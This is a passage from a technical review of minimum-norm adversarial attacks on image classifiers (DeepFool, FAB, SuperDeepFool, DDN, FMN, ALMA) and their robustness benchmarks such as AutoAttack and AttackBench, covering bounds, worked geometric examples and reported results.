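for all images in a sufficiently narrow band around the boundary, where ρ is a chosen number between √2 and 2. Inside this band, no perturbation shorter than t/ρ can change the label, so the attack also gives a lower bound.

The theorem assumes that the score f is smooth, that it is positive everywhere outside some large ball, and that its gradient is not zero anywhere on the boundary. The second assumption keeps the boundary within a bounded region. It fails for many networks, but one can alter the score far from the data to satisfy it. ReLU networks are not smooth, so they are treated as approximations of functions that meet the other two assumptions.

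The proof treats the direction of the gradient and the shape of the boundary separately. Let p be the boundary point nearest to x. When x is close enough to the boundary, the angle between the gradients at x and p is less than a chosen α. The part of the boundary within distance d of p also lies between two parallel planes, each at distance βd from p, for a chosen β between 0 and 1.

To be sure of crossing the boundary, the line from x has to reach the further plane. This plane is (1 + β)d away along the perpendicular, and the angle makes the path at most 1/cos α times as long. Hence

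t ≤ (1 + β)d / cos α.

The line must also reach the plane before leaving the ball of radius d around p, because the planes confine the boundary only inside that ball. The condition β ≤ cos 2α guarantees this. Setting β = cos 2α makes the bound t ≤ 2 cos α · d, so ρ = 2 cos α.

With this choice, a larger permitted angle gives a tighter bound, because it requires a smaller β and a flatter boundary. The lower limit of √2 comes from linking α and β. If α and β both shrink, (1 + β)/cos α approaches 1, so the estimate becomes as accurate as desired for images close enough to the boundary.

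The width of the band depends on how quickly the gradient can change. Brau and colleagues showed that it is at least a constant times the smallest gradient length in a region around the boundary, divided by the largest second derivative there. They chose ρ ≈ 1.461 to make this guaranteed width as large as possible, which gives a constant of about 0.135. (Their proof confuses an ℓ₁ limit with an ℓ₂ limit, but repeating the argument in the ℓ₂ norm gives widths at least as large.)

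For a rough comparison, the average ratio of 74 on the standard CIFAR-10 network would give a width of 0.135/74 ≈ 0.002, about one fiftieth of the typical distance to the boundary. The theorem uses the worst values in the region, not averages, so the width it guarantees would be even smaller. Those worst values are hard to compute for a large network.

Brau and colleagues therefore estimated the width from data. They tested four networks and compared t with the shortest perturbation found by DeepFool and two slower attacks. One of the slower attacks ran up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each penalty weight it tried. With more than two classes, their method follows a separate gradient for each rival class and keeps the shortest result. The first two columns of figures show how far the average distances exceeded the shortest known ones for images within a cutoff distance of the boundary.

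| Network | DeepFool | One gradient per class and bisection | Estimated band width for ρ ≈ 1.461 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 30% | 25% | 0.59 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 25% | 51% | 0.08 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 22% | 71% | 0.13 |
| MicronNet, traffic signs | 26% | 38% | 0.58 |

On the MNIST network, following the initial gradients to the exact boundary gave shorter perturbations than DeepFool. On the other networks, DeepFool's perturbations were shorter, because recomputing the gradients improved the direction enough to outweigh its imprecise stopping point. The true excesses may be larger than these figures, because the shortest known perturbation is only an upper bound on the minimum length.

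The estimated bands contained 11% to 16% of the images in the comparison. For 0.12% to 0.54% of the images in these bands, or one to four images per network, the supposed lower bound t/ρ was higher than the shortest known distance. Even one such image shows that the estimated width was too large for that network. The theorem guarantees the bound for some width but doesn't give that width, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to a width estimated from attacks.

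The bound also does not cover every run of DeepFool. With two classes, it applies if DeepFool finishes in one step and a search then finds the first crossing along that step, because this is the procedure the bound covers. After several steps, the perturbation no longer follows the initial gradient. With more classes, even a single step may move toward a face that is not the nearest.

### What a DeepFool distance measures

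A DeepFool distance is only an upper bound on the true minimum, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that this holds for every minimum-norm attack. Yet researchers often treat the distance as the minimum. Mickisch and colleagues call it an upper bound, but in their experiments they set it equal to the margin, the true distance to the boundary. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses DeepFool to calculate "worst case robustness", including for defences that compress images or reduce their bit depth. These operations can make gradients unreliable, so a large distance may occur because the attack failed rather than because the defence is strong.

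If DeepFool overestimated every distance by 25%, the ranking of images and networks would stay the same, but its error varies from one network to another. On small networks, Marro and Lombardi found a strong linear correlation between exact distances and the shortest distances found by a pool of attacks, and suggested using it to correct the overestimates. This correction may be less reliable for DeepFool alone, because its error varies much more between networks than the pool's.

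DeepFool can overestimate the distance to the boundary more for one network than for another, which distorts comparisons of their robustness. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The smallest median distance from any of the six attacks they tried was 0.16 without pooling and 0.21 with it, an increase of about 30%. DeepFool's medians were 0.40 and 0.90, which suggest that pooling more than doubled the network's robustness. Most of that apparent improvement came from DeepFool performing worse on the network with pooling.

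DeepFool distances are therefore most useful for showing that a network is fragile, and for comparisons where the differences are much larger than the attack's likely error. A line search makes the distances more accurate and takes a few extra forward passes. If the cosine at the resulting boundary point is low, a shorter perturbation exists, but a cosine of 1 does not guarantee that the perturbation is the shortest.

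## Corrected versions that stay close to the original input

A line search can shorten a DeepFool perturbation but can't change its direction. To correct the direction, an attack has to keep track of the original image and continue after the label first changes. Two attacks based on DeepFool do this. Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) uses the original image in every step. SuperDeepFool, by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, runs DeepFool until the label changes and then corrects the whole perturbation.

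### Projecting within the pixel limits

FAB builds the same hyperplanes as DeepFool and selects the nearest. It then finds the closest point on this hyperplane with valid pixel values. DeepFool either ignores the valid pixel range or clips the result to it afterwards.

The closest valid point in the ℓ₂ norm can be found by adding λw to the image, where w is the gradient of the logit difference, and increasing λ from zero. Each pixel value stops when it reaches its limit, and the others continue until the linearised difference is zero. In the earlier clipping example, the pixel values were (0.9, 0.5), the gradient was (3, 4) and the score had to rise by 1. At λ = 0.033 the first pixel reaches 1 and the score has risen by 0.83. Only the second pixel moves after that, until λ = 0.044 gives the closest valid point, (1, 0.675). Clipping gave (1, 0.66), which left the score 0.06 short.

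A program can solve for λ directly, rather than increasing it gradually, by first sorting the pixel values by the λ at which they reach their limits. The running time grows like d log d for d pixel values, which is small compared with the time for a pass through all but the shallowest networks.

When no valid image lies on the hyperplane, FAB moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to whichever end of its valid range brings the linearised difference closest to zero. The resulting image is extreme but still valid, whereas DeepFool's step of length 200 in an earlier example left the set of valid images.

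### Mixing two projections

Let P(x) be the projection of a point x, within the pixel limits, onto the hyperplane computed at the current point xᵢ. An unbiased step would move to P(xᵢ). FAB also projects the original image x₀ onto the same hyperplane and moves to a weighted average:

xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α) P(xᵢ) + α P(x₀).

If the hyperplane were the true boundary, P(x₀) would be the best place to go, because it is the valid point on the hyperplane nearest to the original. But the linearisation was made at xᵢ and may be wrong near P(x₀), so FAB gives most of the weight to P(xᵢ). The weight on the original is

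α = ‖P(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖ / (‖P(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖ + ‖P(x₀) − x₀‖),

up to a maximum of 0.1 in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments and 0.05 on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It shrinks as the current point gets closer to the hyperplane, so FAB doesn't give up a good boundary point for a distant guess.

FAB also overshoots, lengthening both projection steps by 5%, or by 30% on Restricted ImageNet. It then clips the average to the pixel limits.

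### Stepping back and crossing again

FAB runs for a fixed number of iterations, usually 100. Whenever the label changes, it saves the new point if it is the closest to x₀ so far. It then moves a tenth of the way back towards x₀ and continues from there.

The three-class example with a curved logit difference shows the effect. DeepFool reached the boundary at (2, 0.8), although (2, 0) was enough. For simplicity, the steps below omit the pixel limits and the 5% extension, and a tie counts as a change of label. FAB's first step is the same as DeepFool's, to (0.6, 0.8), because the current and original points coincide. In the second step, the current and original points project to (2, 0.8) and (2, 0), and α reaches its maximum of 0.1, so FAB moves to (2, 0.72). The backward step takes it to (1.8, 0.648), and the next crossing is at (2, 0.589).

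Each further round reduces the unnecessary second coordinate by 18%. Ten rounds after the first crossing, it is below 0.1 and the perturbation has length 2.002, compared with 2.154 for DeepFool. More than half of the 18% comes from the backward step, which removes 10% even when α is zero.

After the last iteration, a final search looks for the boundary on the segment between x₀ and the best point found. It treats the logit difference as linear between the two ends, computes where it should be zero, checks the label there and replaces one end. FAB does this three times. (The printed formula has a sign error. If the differences at the two ends are 1 and −1, the crossing should be halfway, but the formula divides by zero.)

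This search doesn't always improve the result. On the ellipse from the previous section, starting from DeepFool's point at distance 0.667, the three trial points are at distances 0.412, 0.461 and 0.465. The boundary is at 0.466, so all three still have the original label, and DeepFool's point remains the best successful one. This usually matters little for FAB because its best point is already close to the boundary when the search starts.

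FAB can also restart from a random point whose distance from x₀ is half the length of the best perturbation found so far. This can help on the ellipse with the start at (0.1, 0). Every gradient on the long axis points along that axis, so FAB, like DeepFool, would end near the tip at a distance of 1.9. At a random point off the axis, the gradient also has an upward or downward component, which can lead FAB to the boundary at a distance of about 1.

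### How much each correction helps

Croce and Hein tested the parts separately with ℓ∞ attacks on an MNIST network adversarially trained in that norm. Without the backward step, mixing the projections already beat DeepFool. With the backward step, mixing still gave better results than α = 0, both with and without restarts. At a budget of 0.35, robust accuracy was 89.8% under DeepFool, 48.7% under a single run of FAB, and 23.8% under FAB with 100 restarts. The last figure still overestimated the network's robustness, since PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 13.8%.

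The main ℓ₂ comparison covers three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, each at five perturbation sizes. Across these 30 cases, robust accuracy (lower means a stronger attack) averaged 56.10% under DeepFool, 36.41% under FAB with 10 restarts and 35.57% under FAB with 100 restarts.

Much of this gap comes from the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, on which DeepFool left an average of 91% and FAB left 16%. Without that network, the averages are 49.18% for DeepFool and 39.57% for FAB, and the gap shrinks from 20.5 points to 9.6. The average ℓ₂ lengths of the successful perturbations show the same pattern.

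| Network | DeepFool | FAB | DeepFool ÷ FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 4.95 | 1.12 | 4.4 |
| MNIST, trained against ℓ₂ attacks | 3.10 | 2.24 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.28 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 0.96 | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ₂ attacks | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.3 |

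Restarts also mattered most on the exceptional network. At an ℓ₂ distance of 1.5, its robust accuracy was 93.0% under DeepFool, 47.0% under one run of FAB and 12.2% under 100 runs. On the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, at a distance of 0.2, robust accuracy was 51.2% under DeepFool and 42.4% under one run of FAB, and 99 more runs lowered it by only another 0.6 points.

FAB is much slower than DeepFool. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one computation of the logit gradients, so 100 restarts of 100 iterations need about 10,000 gradient computations per image. With ten restarts, FAB took 161 seconds for 1,000 MNIST images and 1,209 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A faster version, which considers one chosen class at a time, was almost always stronger than the full version on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but weaker on MNIST.

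### Why rescaling defeats PGD but not FAB

The largest difference between FAB and PGD appeared in the rescaling test mentioned earlier, on a CIFAR-10 network with very large logits. The network's robust accuracy was 90.2% under PGD and 0.3% under FAB. The defence's developers had reported 31.4%, using PGD with a loss they had designed.

PGD failed because the large logits made its loss gradient round to zero. For example, if a class's logit is 2 below the largest, multiplying all the logits by 100 lowers that class's probability from about e⁻² to e⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small for single-precision arithmetic. The step size makes no difference when the gradient is zero, and a step five times as large left the result at 90.2%.

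A common factor in the logits has no effect on FAB. It cancels in the distances to the hyperplanes, in the weight α, which is a ratio of distances, and in the final search, which uses a ratio of logit gaps. Smaller logits and a larger step together brought PGD down to 2.5%, so scale and step size explain nearly all of the difference on this network.

In FAB, the gradient's length relative to the logit gap determines how far away the hyperplane appears, so Croce and Hein's claim that only the gradient's direction matters is too strong. Scale invariance therefore doesn't help when the gradients themselves are misleading, as on the AttackBench network with gradient obfuscation.

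### SuperDeepFool: reach the boundary, then correct the direction

SuperDeepFool separates the two tasks that FAB combines in each step. It starts at x = x₀ and repeats the following operations:

1. Run DeepFool from x until the label changes, and call the resulting point y.
2. Compute w, the gradient at y of the new class's logit minus the original class's logit.
3. Keep only the part of the total perturbation y − x₀ that lies along w, so that x = x₀ + ((y − x₀)·w / ‖w‖₂²) w.
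4. Stop if x has a new label. Otherwise return to the first operation.

A line search at the end moves the result back to the boundary.

The third operation projects x₀ onto the hyperplane that passes through y and is perpendicular to w. This resembles FAB with full weight on P(x₀), except that the hyperplane is computed where DeepFool crossed the boundary instead of at a point along the way. If the boundary is flat, one projection is enough. In the three-class example, DeepFool ended at (2, 0.8), where w is (1, 0), so one projection gives (2, 0).

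The ellipse tests the same operation on a curved boundary. From the start at (0.5, 0.5), DeepFool and a line search led to (0.613, 0.952), a perturbation of (0.113, 0.452) with length 0.4658. The gradient there is (0.306, 1.904). The part of the perturbation along this gradient has length

(0.113 × 0.306 + 0.452 × 1.904) / 1.928 = 0.4641.

The true minimum is 0.4638, so one projection removes most of the remaining excess. The published algorithm does the line search last. In that order, the projection shortens the perturbation only from 0.6670 to 0.6635, but it improves the direction enough that the line search then shortens the perturbation to 0.4638.

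The improvement is larger from (0.5, 0.1), where adding a projection before DeepFool's line search shortens the perturbation from 1.045 to 0.869, 1% above the minimum of 0.859. From (0.1, 0), the projection changes nothing because DeepFool's perturbation already points along the gradient at its endpoint. SuperDeepFool has no restarts, so it ends at the tip of the ellipse.

### Why the two operations alternate

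If the boundary bends towards the image, as the ellipse does, its tangent hyperplane lies beyond the boundary. The projected point then already has a new label, and DeepFool stops after one round. If the boundary bends away from the image, the tangent hyperplane lies on the image's side of the boundary, so the projected point keeps the original label and DeepFool has to run another round.

Suppose the image is at (0, 0) and the other label occupies a disc of radius 3 centred at (0, 4). The nearest boundary point is (0, 1). Let the score be the distance to the edge of the disc, and suppose the attack has taken a detour and reached the edge at (0.6, 1.06), a perturbation of length 1.22. The projection gives (−0.18, 0.90), which still has the original label but is very close to the edge. From there, DeepFool reaches the edge at (−0.18, 1.01), which shortens the perturbation to 1.021. Another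 round shortens it to 1.002.

Each projection shortens the perturbation, and each DeepFool run moves the perturbed input back to the boundary. The second run starts near the boundary, so its linear approximation only has to hold over a shorter distance, and the next projection uses a gradient measured closer to the boundary point nearest the original input.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tested other ways of alternating, using a small CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool alone found perturbations with a median size of 0.15 and used 14 gradients per image.

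| DeepFool steps per round | Projections per round | Median ℓ₂ length | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 22 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.14 | 26 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.11 | 30 |
| Until the label changes | 1 | 0.10 | 32 |

They speculate that repeated projections undo the progress towards the boundary, while a complete DeepFool run guarantees a point that fools the classifier before each correction. This explanation fits the geometry, since a gradient measured far from the boundary is a poor estimate of the boundary's normal.

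The corrected perturbations were closer to perpendicular to the decision boundary. Their average cosine with the gradient at the endpoint rose from well below 0.5 under DeepFool to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on WRN-28-10, though an exactly perpendicular perturbation would have a cosine of 1.

### What the two propositions guarantee

*SuperDeepFool* analyzes the two operations separately. Proposition 1 covers the DeepFool steps. Its published condition is wrong, as an earlier section showed, but the corrected version guarantees that the steps converge to some boundary point if the first step is short enough.

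Proposition 2 claims that repeating the projection without any DeepFool steps makes the perturbations converge to one that is parallel to the gradient at its endpoint. Each projection multiplies the perturbation's length by cos θ, where θ is the angle between the current perturbation and the gradient at its endpoint, so either the length or θ tends to zero. The proof shows only that the angle tends to zero, which isn't enough to show that the perturbations converge. If the angles fell as slowly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the length would converge but the direction could keep changing.

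Even a true limit might not be useful. A perturbation of length zero leaves the original image unchanged, and a perturbation parallel to the gradient may end far from the boundary. If the score depended only on the distance from x₀, every perturbation would already be parallel to the gradient, and the projection would never move the point.

Neither proposition covers the alternation that makes the attack work. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge this and say that even a local guarantee for the complete algorithm requires further analysis. The evidence that SuperDeepFool finds short perturbations is therefore experimental.

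### SuperDeepFool's results

Each cell below gives the fooling rate, the median ℓ₂ length and the average number of gradients per image.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 100%, 0.26, 14 | 100%, 0.09, 25 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.2%, 0.29, 19 | 100%, 0.10, 32 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 99.1%, 0.31, 23 | 100%, 0.09, 37 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, ImageNet | 98.8%, 1.36, 34 | 100%, 0.80, 49 |
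| Defended network, MNIST | 93.4%, 5.31, 43 | 100%, 1.37, 52 |

SuperDeepFool changed every label in these experiments. Its perturbations were between 41% and 74% shorter than DeepFool's, for roughly 20% to 80% more gradients.

The size of the improvement on WRN-28-10 is uncertain. DeepFool's perturbations were 2.9 times as long as SuperDeepFool's in the main comparison, but the line-search experiment described earlier found a smaller gap. Without a line search, the lengths were 0.19 for DeepFool and 0.10 for SuperDeepFool, a ratio of 1.9. With one, they were 0.16 and 0.09, a ratio of 1.8. Both DeepFool lengths are below the 0.26 in the main comparison. Part of the published advantage probably comes from the line search, which DeepFool could use too.

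FAB came close to SuperDeepFool on three of these networks, with medians of 0.11 on WRN-28-10, 0.10 on the normal ResNet-50 and 0.81 on the adversarially trained one. On the defended MNIST network its median was 3.34, more than twice SuperDeepFool's. The description of the experiment gives the number of iterations for FAB but does not mention restarts. Restarts had made a large difference on the defended MNIST network that Croce and Hein used.

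The gradient counts listed for FAB are also hard to compare. FAB is listed as using 10,000 gradients for 1,000 iterations on MNIST but only 100 on WRN-28-10, which also has ten classes, so the two experiments seem to count gradients differently. Cinà and colleagues warn that comparisons by an attack's own developers tend to be too optimistic because networks, implementations and query counts differ between papers. The claim that SuperDeepFool needs far fewer gradients is credible because the attack stops after a few rounds, but a difference between medians of 0.09 and 0.10 is too small to show which attack is more accurate.

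The projection also works in the ℓ∞ norm, using that norm's step formula instead of the ℓ₂ one. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it reduced DeepFool's median perturbation from 0.031 to 0.019 on one and from 0.043 to 0.027 on the other. A targeted version failed on 1.8% of the images tested, and its developers do not know why.

### Replacing an attack in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence at a fixed perturbation budget: two versions of APGD with different losses, FAB, and a black-box method called Square. In July 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers* still described AutoAttack as the de facto standard for testing robustness, so FAB, a descendant of DeepFool, remains part of the usual test.

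Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced the targeted version of APGD, the slowest part of AutoAttack, with SuperDeepFool. They limited SuperDeepFool to ten iterations and scaled down any perturbation that exceeded the ℓ₂ budget of 0.5. They tested the modified attack on six defended CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, modified set | Gradients, AutoAttack | Gradients, modified set |
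|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.3% | 82.1% | 1,259 | 600 |
| B | 76.1% | 76.1% | 1,469 | 668 |
| C | 63.4% | 62.2% | 1,240 | 432 |
| D | 67.6% | 68.4% | 934 | 715 |
| E | 66.4% | 62.5% | 846 | 614 |
| F | 67.6% | 63.4% | 721 | 511 |

The modified set used fewer gradients on every network, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.9. On network D, however, it missed adversarial examples for 0.8% of the images where the original set had found them. A robustness test should not miss adversarial examples to save time, so the modified set is not a safe substitute for AutoAttack.

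The gains of about four points on networks E and F are surprising because, in a separate check on 1,000 images, SuperDeepFool and the attack it replaced fooled the same images with only a handful of exceptions. A four-point gain would correspond to about 40 images. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the gains need confirmation.

A second arrangement avoids the risk by keeping all four attacks and running SuperDeepFool before them. It was up to twice as fast as AutoAttack, even though it contains five attacks, because a fast attack can fool the network on many images before the slower ones start. *Adversarial Frontiers* shows how much this matters. AutoAttack used about 195 forward and backward passes per image on a network that it fooled on every image, and about 7,000 on one that resisted it on 71% of the images. SuperDeepFool also saved more time with a larger budget, which lets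 it fool the network on more images.

### Variants from 2025

Later variants mostly change the length of DeepFool's steps. *Improved DeepFool* (Mikołajczyk, Duda and colleagues, 2025) borrows three ideas from the optimisers used to train networks. The first, momentum, adds a fraction of the previous step to the new one. The second adds a term from Adam, an optimiser that adapts its steps to running averages of the gradients. The third divides every step by a factor γ. The paper also adds a separate refinement stage, which moves the final point back and forth along the last step, halving the movement each time, to settle near the boundary.

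They tested these changes with ResNet-50 and VGG-19 on two reduced versions of ImageNet. The reported perturbations, relative to the size of the image, are about 60 to 200 times smaller for ResNet-50 than for VGG-19. The paper doesn't explain this difference, so comparisons with ordinary DeepFool on the same network are more informative than the sizes themselves.

| Network and data | γ = 1.3 | Momentum of 0.3 | Refinement stage |
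|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | −13% | +13% | −23% |
| ResNet-50, Mini-ImageNet | −7% | +21% | −2% |
| VGG-19, Tiny ImageNet | −16% | +9% | −31% |
| VGG-19, Mini-ImageNet | −12% | +15% | −19% |

The refinement stage shortened the average perturbation in every case, but by very different amounts. Dividing the steps by 1.3 also helped, because shorter steps overshoot the boundary by less. Momentum reached the boundary in slightly fewer iterations but made the perturbations longer. On ResNet-50 with Tiny ImageNet, the Adam-like version needed 1.35 iterations instead of 1.87, but its perturbations were nearly five times as long. These variants can save little time when DeepFool already needs fewer than two iterations.

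The refinement stage nearly doubled or more than doubled the running time in most cases, for example from 129 to 339 milliseconds. Most of that extra time seems avoidable. The stage makes about 39 halvings, but ten are enough to bring the point within a thousandth of the last step's length from the boundary, and single-precision arithmetic can't represent the smallest movements. Because the stage only moves the point along the last step, it doesn't fix the kind of error in direction that FAB and SuperDeepFool correct. The printed procedure doesn't check the label after its last movement and could end just short of the boundary, but the tables give no fooling rates.

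Mikołajczyk and colleagues describe two other recent variants. One is a targeted DeepFool that requires a minimum confidence in the chosen class. The other, YOAO, uses the gradients of all classes to make an adversarial example in one iteration, with a reported 68% increase in success rate over DeepFool. That increase doesn't mean YOAO's perturbations are shorter, since a longer step can also change more labels.

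*SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) applies DeepFool to false signals in a vehicle's internal network to get them past a detector. Its version adds the sum of all the steps so far at each iteration, which amounts to full momentum, and uses a scaling factor to shorten the steps to compensate. It also clips the gradient's entries, on the grounds that very large gradients in recurrent networks could make the perturbation large. In DeepFool's own formula, however, a larger gradient makes the step shorter, so clipping would lengthen the step if the same clipped gradient appeared in both the numerator and the denominator.

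*MiniFool* (2025) uses a general-purpose minimiser instead of DeepFool's polyhedron. It balances the squared deviation from the original input against progress towards a target score, so distance from the original counts throughout the search. The method may leave the label unchanged if changing it would require too large a deviation, and it needs more computation than many other attacks.

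## How it stands against other minimum-norm attacks

Like DeepFool, FAB and SuperDeepFool approximate the decision boundary with hyperplanes. Most other minimum-norm attacks instead follow a gradient in many small steps and control the perturbation's length separately. They usually find shorter perturbations than DeepFool, but they compute far more gradients.

### Searching without a polyhedron

Let L(x) be the current class's logit minus the highest other logit. It is positive while the label is unchanged and zero on the decision boundary.

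Carlini and Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), replaces the condition on the label with a penalty. It minimises

‖r‖₂² + C max(L(x + r), 0).

It also writes each pixel value as (tanh v + 1)/2 and optimises v, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The weight C is hard to choose. Suppose L starts at m and falls at a constant rate g per unit of distance. The minimum then reaches the boundary only if C is at least 2m/g², so making the gradient ten times as steep reduces the necessary weight by a factor of a hundred. The attack must therefore search for C separately for each image, as the earlier L-BFGS method did. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best weights for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

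The DDN attack has no penalty weight. It sets a length ε, initially 1, and repeatedly takes a step along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that doesn't depend on the gradient's length, then rescales the perturbation to length ε. If the current point has a new label, DDN multiplies ε by 1 − γ, and otherwise by 1 + γ. Once the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, further steps no longer change its direction, and the perturbed image moves back and forth across the boundary as ε changes slightly. DDN took less than ten minutes for 1,000 ImageNet images, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took over 35 hours.

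DDN works only in the ℓ₂ norm. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to ℓ₁, ℓ∞ and ℓ₀, which counts the changed pixel values. Its attack, FMN, treats ε as an upper limit, so it shortens a perturbation only if it is longer than ε. FMN follows the gradient of L instead of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The step size and the rate at which ε changes shrink during the run.

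*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) introduces ALMA, which returns to a penalty but adjusts its weight during a single run. At every step, ALMA resets the weight to the current slope of the penalty function, so the weight rises while the label is unchanged and falls afterwards. These updates made the weight fluctuate, so ALMA averages it over recent steps. On one MNIST image, averaging reduced the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also divides L by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so, like DeepFool, it is insensitive to the scale of the logits. It can minimise colour or perceptual differences as well as norms.

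The primal-dual attacks in *PDPGD* (2021), PDGD and PDPGD, also adjust the weight as they run. Both use the sum of the perturbation's size and a weighted misclassification term. They change the perturbation to lower this sum and the weight to raise it, so the weight grows as long as the label stays the same. PDGD uses ordinary gradient steps for both. PDPGD is for norms with kinks, where the gradient is undefined, and handles the norm with a proximal step, which finds the best compromise between a small norm and staying near the current perturbation. For ℓ₁, this step moves every entry towards zero by the same amount and sets the smallest entries to exactly zero.

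### Where the linear estimate survives

FMN still uses DeepFool's distance formula at the start. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it sets the limit to

ε = ‖r‖_p + L(x + r)/‖∇L(x + r)‖_q,

the current length plus the linear estimate of the remaining distance. At the original image r is zero, so the limit is the distance to the runner-up's face of the local polyhedron. If the step size is larger than this, FMN's first ℓ₂ step ends exactly where DeepFool's would with two classes. Pintor and colleagues used initial ℓ₂ step sizes of 1, 5 and 10, while the typical distances on their CIFAR-10 networks were below 1, so this must have happened often.

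With more than two classes, FMN computes fewer gradients than DeepFool because it considers only the runner-up. In the affine three-class example, its first limit ε is 2, although class 3 is only 1 away. With a large enough step, it moves to (2, 0), where the label is class 3. The next steps use class 3's gradient while ε shrinks, which turns the perturbation towards the optimum at (0.6, 0.8). DeepFool avoids this detour by comparing the distances to all the faces first.

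After the first success, FMN drops the estimate and changes ε by small percentages. APGD-min, a minimum-norm version of APGD introduced in *Adversarial Frontiers*, also uses a linear estimate for the first radius and changes the radius gradually afterwards. The estimate saves steps. DDN instead starts at a radius of 1 and, with γ = 0.05, needs 45 consecutive reductions to reach 0.1, a typical distance for a standard CIFAR-10 network. But FMN can also run without the estimate. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes FMN's settings automatically, describes a version that starts with an infinite radius, so the first steps are unrestricted.

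### The leaders in AttackBench

DDN and APGD share first place in AttackBench's ℓ₂ ranking for CIFAR-10, with 92.9 points each. The targeted version of APGD follows with 92.2, then PDGD with 91.7 and FMN with 90.8. DDN also leads on ImageNet. DeepFool's average of 40.6 is far behind, but it includes the network with gradient obfuscation, on which both DeepFool and FAB scored close to zero. The table shows how much this network affects the average.

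| Attack | Average of five networks | Average without gradient obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 92.9 | 95.3 |
| APGD, original code | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| PDGD, AdvLib | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| FMN, AdvLib | 90.8 | 93.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner, AdvLib | 81.8 | 82.5 |
| ALMA, AdvLib | 76.0 | 85.7 |
| FAB, AdvLib | 75.4 | 94.0 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 40.6 | 50.5 |

Without that network, FAB is second only to DDN among these attacks, while DeepFool gains ten points but still ranks last. Projecting onto hyperplanes, as FAB does, can therefore compete with the best methods if the attack keeps correcting the perturbation and the gradients are informative.

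Cinà and colleagues credit the success of the top-ranked attacks mainly to two features. Nearly all of these attacks normalise or project the gradient, so that its length doesn't set the length of the step, and none uses a fixed step size. Only a few use momentum or the Adam optimiser. DeepFool, by contrast, uses the gradient's length to set its step. This failed on the network with gradient obfuscation, where DDN scored 83.2 and FMN scored 81.2. FMN also starts from the linear estimate, but it probably scored well because it can shrink the radius again after a bad estimate.

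The top attacks share these features, but AttackBench did not test the features by adding or removing them one at a time. They are also not enough on their own. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Cinà and colleagues list among the attacks with normalised gradients, came third on ImageNet in Foolbox's implementation, but ART's version came last on CIFAR-10 with 22.6.

### Whole curves and combined attacks

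*Adversarial Frontiers* extends the comparison from single attacks to combinations of attacks. It covers 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. It uses AttackBench's score to measure the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, rather than robust accuracy at one size.

The seven attacks in the pool are PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, APGD-min, ALMA, DDN and σ-zero, which is for the ℓ₀ norm only. Each run uses at most 1,000 forward and backward passes. The pool also includes runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, for most of the attacks, five random restarts. As in AttackBench, the smallest perturbation found for each image serves as the reference.

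Running everything would take too much computation, so a greedy procedure chooses a combination that takes less. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more passes to whichever run improves the average score most per additional pass. This produced combinations of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image for each norm, each containing the smaller ones. The procedure used 17 of the networks, and the other 13 tested the result. Average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the choice of attacks generalized well to new networks.

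The ℓ₂ combinations contain ALMA, PDGD and APGD-min, but neither DDN nor FMN. DDN leads AttackBench's ranking but was left out because it added too little to what the other attacks had already found. ALMA's AttackBench average is much lower because it did badly on certain networks, but it scored above 98 on two of the five, ahead of DDN. An unreliable attack can therefore add more to a combination than one that ranks higher.

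The next table compares the 12,000-pass combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks. The last column gives robust accuracy at the standard budget for each norm, where a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Norm | AutoAttack's average score | Combination's average score | Networks with at least as high a score | Networks with at least as low a robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 | 10 |
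| ℓ₂ | 97.1 | 99.6 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.6 | 10 | 5 |

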